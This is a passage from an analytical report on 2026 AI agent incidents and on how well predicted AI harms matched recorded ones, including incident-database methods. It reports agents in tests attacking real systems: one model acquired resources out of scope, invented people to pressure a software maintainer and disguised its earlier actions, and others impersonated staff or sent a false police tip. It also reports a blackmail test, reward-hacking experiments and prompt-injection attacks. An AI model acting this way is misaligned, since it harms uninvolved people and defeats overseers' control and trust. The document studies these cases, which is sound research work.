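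Two experiments with Mythos 5 explain the change. In the first, researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. In the second, the researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI attack, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs.

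Weakening the model's mistaken belief did not make the attack less likely until the researchers removed all doubt. When they inserted a plain statement that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The belief therefore mattered, but mostly as an excuse the model could use while any uncertainty remained.

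The replays have a weakness, since each one begins with a long record of the model already behaving badly, and this record itself affects what it does next. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic also used language models to grade many of the results, and it is investigating its own product. METR has begun an independent investigation of the four incidents, which is separate from the report on Anthropic's research that The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

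In July Anthropic noted that its newest model was the one that stopped its attack by itself. When researchers replayed that run, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Mythos 5 sought resources as a means to an end, and in that respect its conduct closely matches Omohundro's early argument. It needed an email account to upload its package and a phone number to get the account, so it tried to obtain money to pay for the number. None of this was part of the exercise. Anthropic found no attempt to avoid oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is reassuring about secret goals, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on an AI having them.

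### Fake identities in a British test

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in its tests. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and the project's maintainer was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

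The sources disagree on the number of actions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, attributes 15 of 17 actions to Mythos 5 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published two days after AISI's report. AISI's page now gives a total of 19, with 17 by Mythos 5. AISI may have revised its figures, or IST may have mistaken the 17 actions by Mythos 5 for the total.

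Neither figure is a good measure of frequency, because one agent took most of the actions in a single continuous effort. Runs are a better unit. GPT-5.6 Sol acted out of bounds in one of its 35 runs, which leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages and usable accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

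Test design explains some of this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

At first AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. A follow-up in October made a misunderstanding less plausible. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often continued after researchers told it that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The PyPI upload had stopped when the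 researchers made the facts unmistakable, so a clear correction seems to work only in some situations.

A year earlier, some AISI researchers had warned against reading too much into anecdotes about scheming. AISI's report follows much of that advice. It gives the number of runs, describes the faulty prompts, and makes no claim about what the agent believed.

### Forty agents and answers that did not exist

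On 20 October 2026, about 40 agents began searching the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrator credentials and private test records. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, had told them to find the official answers to certain problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, but those problems did not exist. Trajectory Labs had also told the agents never to stop or give up, according to *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* in Tom's Hardware.

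Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, the agents had made more than 36,000 requests to the site and sent 487 messages, posing as Epoch employees in some of them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers this and two later events that month, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs says it never asked for intrusions or impersonation, but admits it should have asked Epoch's permission first. It suspended its tests on 2 November.

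The case looks like a textbook example of a badly stated objective, but Trajectory Labs had stated it badly on purpose. An agent that obeys an order never to give up on an impossible task has no acceptable way to finish. The test therefore shows what agents may do under that pressure and reveals little about how often ordinary users create it. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch has not independently verified, as GeekWeek notes in *Niewinny asystent?*

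### How much do badly designed tests explain?

IST observed that in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, the testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The Matplotlib and Epoch cases, which IST's analysis doesn't cover, fit this pattern less well.

| Case | Internet access | Developer's safety filters | Task |
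|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Intended | Not known | Open-ended work on software projects |
| Hugging Face | Forbidden | Partly off | A test of exploiting software |
| Anthropic's incidents | Left open by mistake | Off | A simulated break-in, sometimes with an unreachable target |
| AISI | Intended | Hacking filters off | A simulated break-in, sometimes with a faulty prompt |
| Epoch AI | Available | Built-in filters on, according to GeekWeek | Impossible by design |

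Bad test design explains how agents could reach strangers and probably some of their persistence, but not the rest of their behaviour. An open connection gave Mythos 5 the chance to attack a maintainer, but three other models given the same chance in the replays mostly didn't take it.

Some of the cases also have a common origin. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after a mistake by Irregular, and OpenAI reported a similar case. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem. As security failures, these cases are closer to one than to several. They are better evidence of how the models behave, since systems from three companies attacked real targets when the same kind of mistake allowed it.

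Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but one incident suggests that milder forms can still occur without such a request. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police.

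The incidents also prompted new laboratory work on a possible cause. According to MINT Research, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model without the usual alignment training, using 80 environments that let it earn rewards by cheating. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, the resulting model escaped its test environment in 11% of runs. An earlier version of the model misbehaved less. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can teach it to overstep in other ways. It doesn't show that this caused the July incidents, and in its September assessment Anthropic could find no single cause in Mythos 5's training.

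A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it behave better or worse. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle less often when it concluded that it was being tested. In Anthropic's 2026 simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model that suspects an ethics test has a reason to behave well, while one that suspects a hacking exercise has a reason to think hacking is allowed. Laboratory results from one kind of test are therefore poor predictors of how a model will behave in the other.

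### From indicators to indications

Six months before the summer's disclosures, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for IST, proposed a way to track such evidence. The method comes from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of a coming attack. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if anyone observed it, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, an agent acquiring resources without permission is an indicator, while the record of an agent inside Hugging Face's servers is an indication.

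They list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- pursuit of unintended goals that seemed correct in training
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where people can no longer correct the system and harm is widespread. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.

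In August, IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases at Level 2 because they had moved beyond testing and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. The first reason is debatable, because the agents were all being tested and only their victims' systems were in production. If "production" refers only to the AI, the cases can qualify for Level 2 only through unauthorised resource acquisition. IST's February report joined the two conditions with "or", but its August article joins them with "and".

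The AISI case could arguably be rated higher too. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and cases that combine three or more indicators. IST itself found three in this case (deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition), and the agent had disguised its earlier activity. However, Level 4 also refers to widespread incidents in production and measurable harm, and AISI found no harm. The report's summary doesn't specify whether a case must meet all these conditions or only some.

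Level 2 also does not clearly mark a change, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already written in February that all seven indicators had appeared in experiments, research and production. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of discovering what they were doing, so its case is evidence of warning signs rather than loss of control.

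### What posts on X can establish

Cases from companies and institutes leave out most ordinary users. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government funds through AISI, looks for their cases in public posts. Its researchers, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs, collected posts from the social network X that mentioned AI models and suspicious behaviour and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. The team used language models to help screen and score the posts, and removed duplicates.

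Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) gives the results that the team published in April. The team identified 698 incidents in 183,420 posts dated October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly count rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The Observatory reported more than 300 incidents for July, nearly twice as many as in June.

If July's total was almost double June's, June had roughly 150 to 160 incidents, about half the number in the last month of the earlier study. The count may have fallen by half in the spring and then recovered in July. Alternatively, the Observatory may have changed its searches or criteria, in which case combining the two series into one trend would be misleading.

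The definition is also broad. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory counts cases with clear evidence of scheming or of behaviour related to scheming. An agent that ignores a minor instruction can therefore appear in the same total as one that lies to its user to get around a safeguard.

A good post can establish that an incident happened. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted screenshots of an agent that kept deleting her emails while she told it to stop. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 1542, one of 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity that Atherton counted among the additions for May to July. The screenshots showed Yue's instructions and the agent's actions, but not why the agent acted as it did. She attributed this to the agent losing her original instruction when it compressed the record of a long session, which would make the case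 a failure of memory rather than scheming.

Most posts come from people who are harder to identify. Someone can fake a screenshot or leave out the earlier message in which they told the agent to misbehave, and a program that scores the visible text can't detect what is missing. Posts also come only from people who noticed the behaviour, use X and thought it worth sharing. Competent deception would be the least likely behaviour to appear, because the user would not know about it.

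The monthly totals are even harder to interpret, because only the companies that run the agents know how many tasks those agents carried out. News of the Hugging Face attack may also have encouraged people to post their own cases in July.

The OECD's automated monitor then logged news coverage of the July count as one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Anyone counting the monitor's entries would therefore count more than 300 reported incidents as one.

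## How well have predicted harms matched recorded ones?

People warned about chatbot-related delusions and break-ins by AI agents, and cases of both have now been recorded. These two examples are a poor guide to how often warnings prove right, because people remember the ones that seem to have come true. A fairer check compares a whole list of predicted harms with a whole list of recorded ones.

### Developers, researchers and the news

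Rao and colleagues, whose survey of model cards showed how rarely developers describe risks, also made this comparison. They sorted three collections into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository:

- developers' warnings: 37,401 mentions of risk, from the 64,116 model cards with a risk section
- researchers' warnings: 967 risks from a later version of the repository
- recorded harms: the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in January 2025

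| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, with the next row | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

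Developers wrote mostly about biased models and models that don't work well. These two domains made up 51% of the incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. They wrote far less about deliberate misuse, and often in vague terms. One video model's card warned only that it "outputs realistic faces". Fraud, scams and manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, including deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

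Inequality, jobs, the concentration of power and the environment made up a much larger share of the research than of the incidents. Attacks on AI systems and leaks of private information each made up 6% of the research, but leaks made up 7% of the incidents and attacks only 1%.

Some of these gaps are too small to trust. People labelled the researchers' risks by hand, but GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. It put 32 risks, about 3% of the repository, under malicious use when people had put them elsewhere. If it did the same with incidents, much of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents could come from the labelling. The gap between developers and incidents is too wide for labelling to explain much of it.

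The developers' column is also puzzling. Rao and colleagues give 44% and 37% as shares of the 2,863 risks left after they removed duplicates. They give the same two figures in the comparison, which they say counts all 37,401 mentions. Developers copy so many risk sections from each other that it would be surprising if the shares were the same with and without duplicates.

The results also depend on the taxonomy. *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez et al., 2024) had already classified the AIID using DeepMind's categories. Rao and colleagues report that it found most incidents arose from the way people interact with AI, and that harms fell most often under "human autonomy and integrity" or "representation and toxicity". In the table above, human-computer interaction accounts for only 2%. Both results can be right. For example, a scam with a cloned voice counts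 as malicious use in MIT's scheme, but it works through an interaction between a person and a convincing fake.

### Is a mismatch a mistake?

Rao and colleagues describe the shortage of warnings about misuse and misinformation as a blind spot. The percentages alone don't establish that, because they measure each harm's share of mentions, not how often researchers expected it to happen. A researcher who lists one way AI could start a war and one way it could get a name wrong isn't predicting that the two will happen equally often. People also have good reason to write more about catastrophes than about minor harms, even when the catastrophes are rarer.

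The lists also cover different kinds of AI system. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face were language models, while the AIID includes cars, warehouse robots and recommendation systems. Someone who publishes a model for sorting film reviews has little reason to mention deepfake scams, so leaving them out is not a failed prediction.

A bigger problem is that many of the "predictions" came after the events with which Rao and colleagues compared them. The model cards date from July 2024 or earlier, and the AIID contains incidents from many years before that. The table compares what three groups emphasise, but it can't show which of them predicted a harm before it happened.

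Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking, since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace to one system. They may be right, but they treat more warnings than news coverage as foresight and fewer as a blind spot, so this interest could hardly have counted against the researchers. Wage and employment data would show much more directly than a count of news stories whether AI is worsening jobs or inequality, as the researchers warned.

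### Counts that reach into 2026

Newer collections contain an even larger share of deliberate misuse. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Malicious use made up 43% of them and system failures 13%.

More than two thirds of the 9,001 incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which Rao and colleagues did not use, so the figures do not establish that the share of misuse doubled from 22% in 20 months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also describes substantial actual harm from misuse and crime, but its incident charts use the same monitor, so it is not independent confirmation.

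Between two copies of the AIID's MIT labels, malicious use rose from 157 incidents to 283, moving from third place to first, while system failures fell from 270 to 261. A growing database doesn't normally lose incidents, so the software must have relabelled some old ones. Relabelling may also explain part of the rise in malicious use.

The kind of misuse may have changed too. In Rao and colleagues' data, almost all malicious use was fraud or disinformation, and very little involved cyberattacks or weapons. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, cyberattacks and weapons made up 18% of incidents and fraud 12%. Attacks on AI systems made up 9% and privacy leaks 6%, the reverse of their order in the AIID. By this count, the researchers who gave attacks on AI systems as much space as leaks look more accurate, although the two collections may simply select different stories.

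Incidents involving the AI agents of 2026 are hard to identify in such totals, because an agent that breaks into a company could be classified as a cyberattack, a security failure or a system pursuing its own goals. That last category made up less than 1% of Rao and colleagues' incidents. Atherton counted 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity among the 148 additions to the AIID for May to July 2026, which suggests that agents were still a small part of the database.

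### Did companies warn their investors first?

Allmendinger and colleagues also tested warnings that came before the events. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their important risks in regular filings, and they can be sued for misleading investors. The team found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed such a report both before and after. They used MIT's subdomains to check whether the earlier report had mentioned the same type of risk as the incident involved.

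In 45% of cases, the company involved had already warned of that type of risk. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had not warned of that type of risk and did not mention it in its next filing either.

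If a company warns of every type of risk, its warnings will match any incident that occurs, so the team estimated how many matches would occur by chance. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times, counting the matches after each shuffle.

| Type of incident | Warned of beforehand | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the balance of power | 1% | 29% |

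The companies predicted system failures only slightly better than chance. However, this test understates the accuracy of specialized companies. If nearly all of a carmaker's incidents are crashes, shuffling them changes nothing, so an accurate warning about crashes looks no better than chance. The result is much clearer for harms to society, where the companies' predictions produced far fewer matches than chance would have.

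Companies may still have foreseen these harms. The law requires them to report risks that investors face, and a company can expect to damage the news business without expecting to lose money from it. The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing also fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But after ChatGPT's release, companies listed a wider range of AI risks, which raises the number of matches even if their foresight didn't improve.

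### Text generators and the misuse OpenAI expected

Specific warnings are easier to score than categories of harm. A predicted harm may have occurred as described, occurred in another form, or not been observed. Some warnings are too vague to score.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent English, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The paper on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as quoted in Educative's *Navigating Risks*, listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays and abuse of legal processes as potential misuses. Spam, phishing and fraudulent essays have since occurred as described.

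OpenAI had focused mostly on influence operations, in which a government or other group covertly tries to sway public opinion. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. It had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

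OpenAI originally designed its detection around the harms it expected, such as political disinformation. Such a system should find expected misuse more easily, which makes OpenAI's report of unexpected misuse more convincing. But OpenAI did not publish what share of misuse each type made up, and a skilled influence operation might have escaped notice.

OpenAI had also expected the danger to come from long articles, because earlier propagandists had written them by hand, so it limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study later found that such limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater risk. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five influence operations that used its models, none of which seemed to have gained a meaningful audience. Propagandists did use text generators, as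 OpenAI had predicted, but in a different form and with less visible effect than it had feared.

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) cannot be scored in this way, because no event would clearly confirm or refute its warning of "significant threats to information integrity and the social fabric". Its laboratory experiments were sound and showed that GPT-3 could imitate a terrorist's manifesto and the discussions on a neo-Nazi forum.

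### Hackers and cleaning robots

Miles Brundage, the first-named author of OpenAI's 2022 post, had earlier led a broader forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It covered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. Brundage and his colleagues argued that AI would take over the skilled labour in hacking, letting attackers reach more targets with fewer people.

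In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm and split the operation into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, and said that a small number of the attempts succeeded. Claude also reported finding passwords that didn't work.

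This is close to what Brundage and colleagues described, but it came more than seven years after their report, outside the five-year window. Almost all the evidence also comes from the company whose product the attackers used. The forecast covered other attackers as well as governments. In August 2025 Anthropic had reported that a single criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for it. That case is at least as good a match for the prediction that attacks would need fewer people.

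The same 2018 report contains a scenario in which a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb enters a finance ministry, tidies up, and explodes when it recognises the minister's face. Nothing like this has been reported. Scoring the whole report as a success or a failure would mean ignoring either this scenario or the earlier one.

### The election deepfakes of 2024

Before the many elections of 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world. It warned that AI was amplifying false information that could destabilise societies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a post-election review by computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covers every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world.

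They first asked whether each case was meant to deceive, and found that 39 were not. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice used a cloned one to read out his typed messages, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid reprisals. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making the same content without AI would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. A human impersonator could have recorded the best-known one, a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary.

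Fakes made without AI were also far more common than AI-generated ones. One American project found them seven times as often, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI lowers the cost of producing false content but not of spreading it, and that such content mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

Their review has limits. They had publicly predicted this outcome, and they also decided which cases counted as deceptive. WIRED's list may have missed a lot, especially in private messages. At a few hundred dollars per fake, 10,000 videos would cost millions. They did not measure what voters believed, so they showed that AI was unnecessary for these fakes, but not that the fakes had no effect.

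*Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports the finding but disputes the explanation. It reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. If these risks are holding people back, deception could increase in later elections wherever either risk falls, even if spreading a video remains as hard as before.

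Deceptive fakes have continued to appear. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. People had feared this kind of fake, but Connolly still won easily. Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the outcome of a national election, although a small effect in a close race would be very hard to detect.

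### Biological weapons

Many researchers have warned that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. No biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help is publicly known. But biological attacks were extremely rare before chatbots, so the absence of a known case over a few years is weak evidence that the risk is small.

Without waiting for a biological attack, researchers can test whether language models would help novices with the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to both language models and the internet, and the others access to the internet only.

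Four of the 77 novices with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. On the cell culture task alone, 69% of those with models succeeded and 55% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

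The trial counts against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into capable virologists. It does not rule out a moderate benefit, and it can't show how much later models help novices or how much any model helps trained biologists. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. These precautions are not evidence that anyone received such help.

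| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| People will use text generators for spam, phishing and student essays | Occurred as described |
| Text generators will produce long political disinformation | Occurred in another form, with little visible effect |
| GPT-3's extremist text will threaten "the social fabric" | Cannot be scored |
| AI will let a few hackers attack many targets | Occurred as described, but late |
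| A cleaning robot will assassinate a minister | Not observed |
| Deepfakes will deceive voters and swing elections | Fakes occurred; no swing observed |
| Chatbots will help novices build biological weapons | Not observed |

By the same standard, the delusions Østergaard warned about occurred as he described, though their cause is still disputed. The resource-seeking by machines that Omohundro warned about also occurred, but with more actors involved than he imagined.

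### A harm that few people had listed

Checking old warnings against recorded harms can't reveal harms that nobody warned about. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, suddenly stopped it from having sexual conversations. Many users said their companion's personality had vanished, and described something like bereavement. Moderators of one user forum posted links to suicide helplines.

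Most lists of AI risks described what a system might do to people while it was running. DeepMind's list included relying too much on a chatbot but did not treat losing access to one as a separate risk. A broad heading such as "psychological harm" would cover that loss, but few people reading it in 2022 would have thought to plan for the removal of a feature.

### Hindsight, selection and prevention

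Events seem more predictable once we know they happened. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. After the trips, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Someone reading the 2018 report today is in a similar position, because the passage on automated hacking now seems obvious.

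Selection adds to the problem. If 100 researchers each make a different prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will be right by luck, and journalists will call those five. Sceptics also select their examples. Kapoor and Narayanan list the fears about misinformation that followed GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA and AI photo editing on phones, and none of these fears came true as expected. Their list omits sexual deepfakes of real people, though they acknowledge elsewhere in the essay that these are a real danger.

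A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. OpenAI monitored GPT-3 for influence operations because people had warned about them, so finding few might mean that the monitoring worked. Some evidence counts against this explanation. Meta's LLaMA was far more powerful than GPT-2, and once people could run it on their own computers in 2023, no company could monitor what they did with it. Kapoor and Narayanan had still seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with such models by the end of 2024. OpenAI's pilot with longer texts was a similar but smaller test, since the company relaxed a precaution and watched what happened, but nobody can responsibly test the safeguards against biological weapons that way.

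## How are harm frameworks revised as cases accumulate?

When Replika's users lost their AI companions in 2023, few lists of AI risks had a category for this kind of harm. Editors have to revise a framework before it can cover a new kind of harm, and they can do so by changing what counts as an incident, adding a category, or adding a field to every record. AI companies also revise the rules they set for their own models, sometimes after an incident and sometimes in response to a competitor.

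### The backlog at the AI Incident Database

In late 2022 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held more than 300 incidents, and its editors had a backlog of submissions that did not meet the definition of an incident. McGregor and colleagues gave examples when they announced the split between incidents and issues. One news story described a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy but had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned about deepfakes in internet relationships without citing a specific case. In a third, researchers had fooled software by slightly altering street signs, but nobody had exploited the weakness.

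Before the database added an "issue" category, editors could only accept a report as an incident or leave it out. They had at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but no known case in which the system had misidentified someone. They could have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy, but the database requires that the AI system made a difference, and human guards might have caused the same harm without it. McGregor and colleagues explained that the new category let editors keep such reports without deciding whether the system's existence counted as an incident.

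The new definitions also dealt with the volume of cases by classifying repeats of the same failure as variants of the first incident. McGregor and colleagues proposed a numbering scheme in which "AIID:72.3" would mean the third variant of Incident 72. A plain number would still refer to the original incident, so older citations would keep working.

Issues are listed separately, so adding them did not increase the count of incidents. Repeats of an incident are recorded as variants without their own incident numbers, which keeps the count lower.

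### Twice as many risks, one more category

The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown by adding other people's frameworks. The first version, from August 2024, had 777 risks in 23 subdomains. Its *Repository Updates* (2024) set out a plan to add frameworks every quarter in 2025 and to publish any changes in definitions. Version 4, announced that December in its *Repository Update* (2025), added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. According to its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository now has more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, in 24 subdomains. The added subdomain covers risks from interactions between AI systems.

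The number of risks has more than doubled, while the number of subdomains has grown by one. This may mean that the original categories were well chosen, or that they are so broad that almost anything fits. The team works from published frameworks, so a new kind of incident affects the repository only after someone has included it in a framework.

AVID, a database of weaknesses in AI systems, was revised more directly in response to actual failures. Its maintainers reorganised it around four kinds of system, one of which covers complete applications, agents and groups of agents. They explained that many serious failures now happen in the system around a model. In one of their examples, attackers could use hidden instructions to run their own code through a program called GPT Academic.

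### New fields for AI agents

In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything, though nobody documented any harm to a Copilot customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a database designed to separate these two kinds of case.

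A search of 17 kinds of source found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Every record has fields for the agent's role, its autonomy, its tools, what triggered the event and how any safeguards performed. Other databases cover some of this in prose or in optional taxonomies, but don't require it. If the sources don't provide the information for a field, it is marked "unknown". Another field records how the event became public.

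| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this percentage depends heavily on what people publish. If researchers had reported twice as many flaws with the same results, it would have fallen to 27% without any reduction in harm. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Someone was harmed in 24% of these, but the share rose to 31% when they excluded one website that publishes a lot of security research.

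The new fields are most useful for checking what tests miss. In each of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases for agents, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. An agent that passed every case could still delete a database with no attacker involved, as Replit's agent reportedly did.

A new field can't be filled in if nobody published the facts. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how safeguards performed, and a field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487. A second person reviewed every record but could see the original labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't claim to have measured agreement. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

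### Adding a category without creating a false trend

Sidhu and colleagues ask how to keep categories meaningful as technology changes while keeping old and new figures comparable. They point out that a taxonomy of technical methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Somebody therefore has to add categories, but readers may then mistake a new category for a new harm.

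Suppose an invented database adds the category "agent exceeded authority" on 1 January 2026. Until then, its editors filed such cases under "malfunction".

| Period | Version | Exceeded authority, as first recorded | Malfunction, as first recorded | Exceeded authority, recoded | Malfunction, recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 1 | No category | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| July–December 2025 | 1 | No category | 36 | 10 | 26 |
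| January–June 2026 | 2 | 14 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| July–December 2026 | 2 | 17 | 30 | 17 | 30 |

Agent cases and other malfunctions had both been rising steadily since early 2025. However, a chart of the original labels would show agent cases jumping from zero to 14 and malfunctions falling by 22%. A journalist who saw it might wrongly report that agents had suddenly got out of control while other software had become more reliable.

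The editors can repair the series in four steps:

1. They write a definition of the new category, with borderline examples, and reread every entry from 2025. Rereading only the malfunctions would miss any agent cases that someone had filed elsewhere.
2. They store the new label next to the old one, each with its version number and date, so that anyone can reproduce the earlier figures.
3. They ask a second person to label a sample from both years without seeing the dates, in case the editors look harder for agent cases in 2026.
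4. They mark an entry "unknown" if the reports don't reveal what the agent had permission to do. If two of the malfunctions from late 2025 were unclear, the recoded figure would be 10 to 12 rather than 10, and the rise to 14 would be less certain.

American health statisticians did something similar when they adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999. They coded deaths from 1996 under both the old and new versions, which let them estimate how much of each apparent change in deaths from a given cause came from the new classification.

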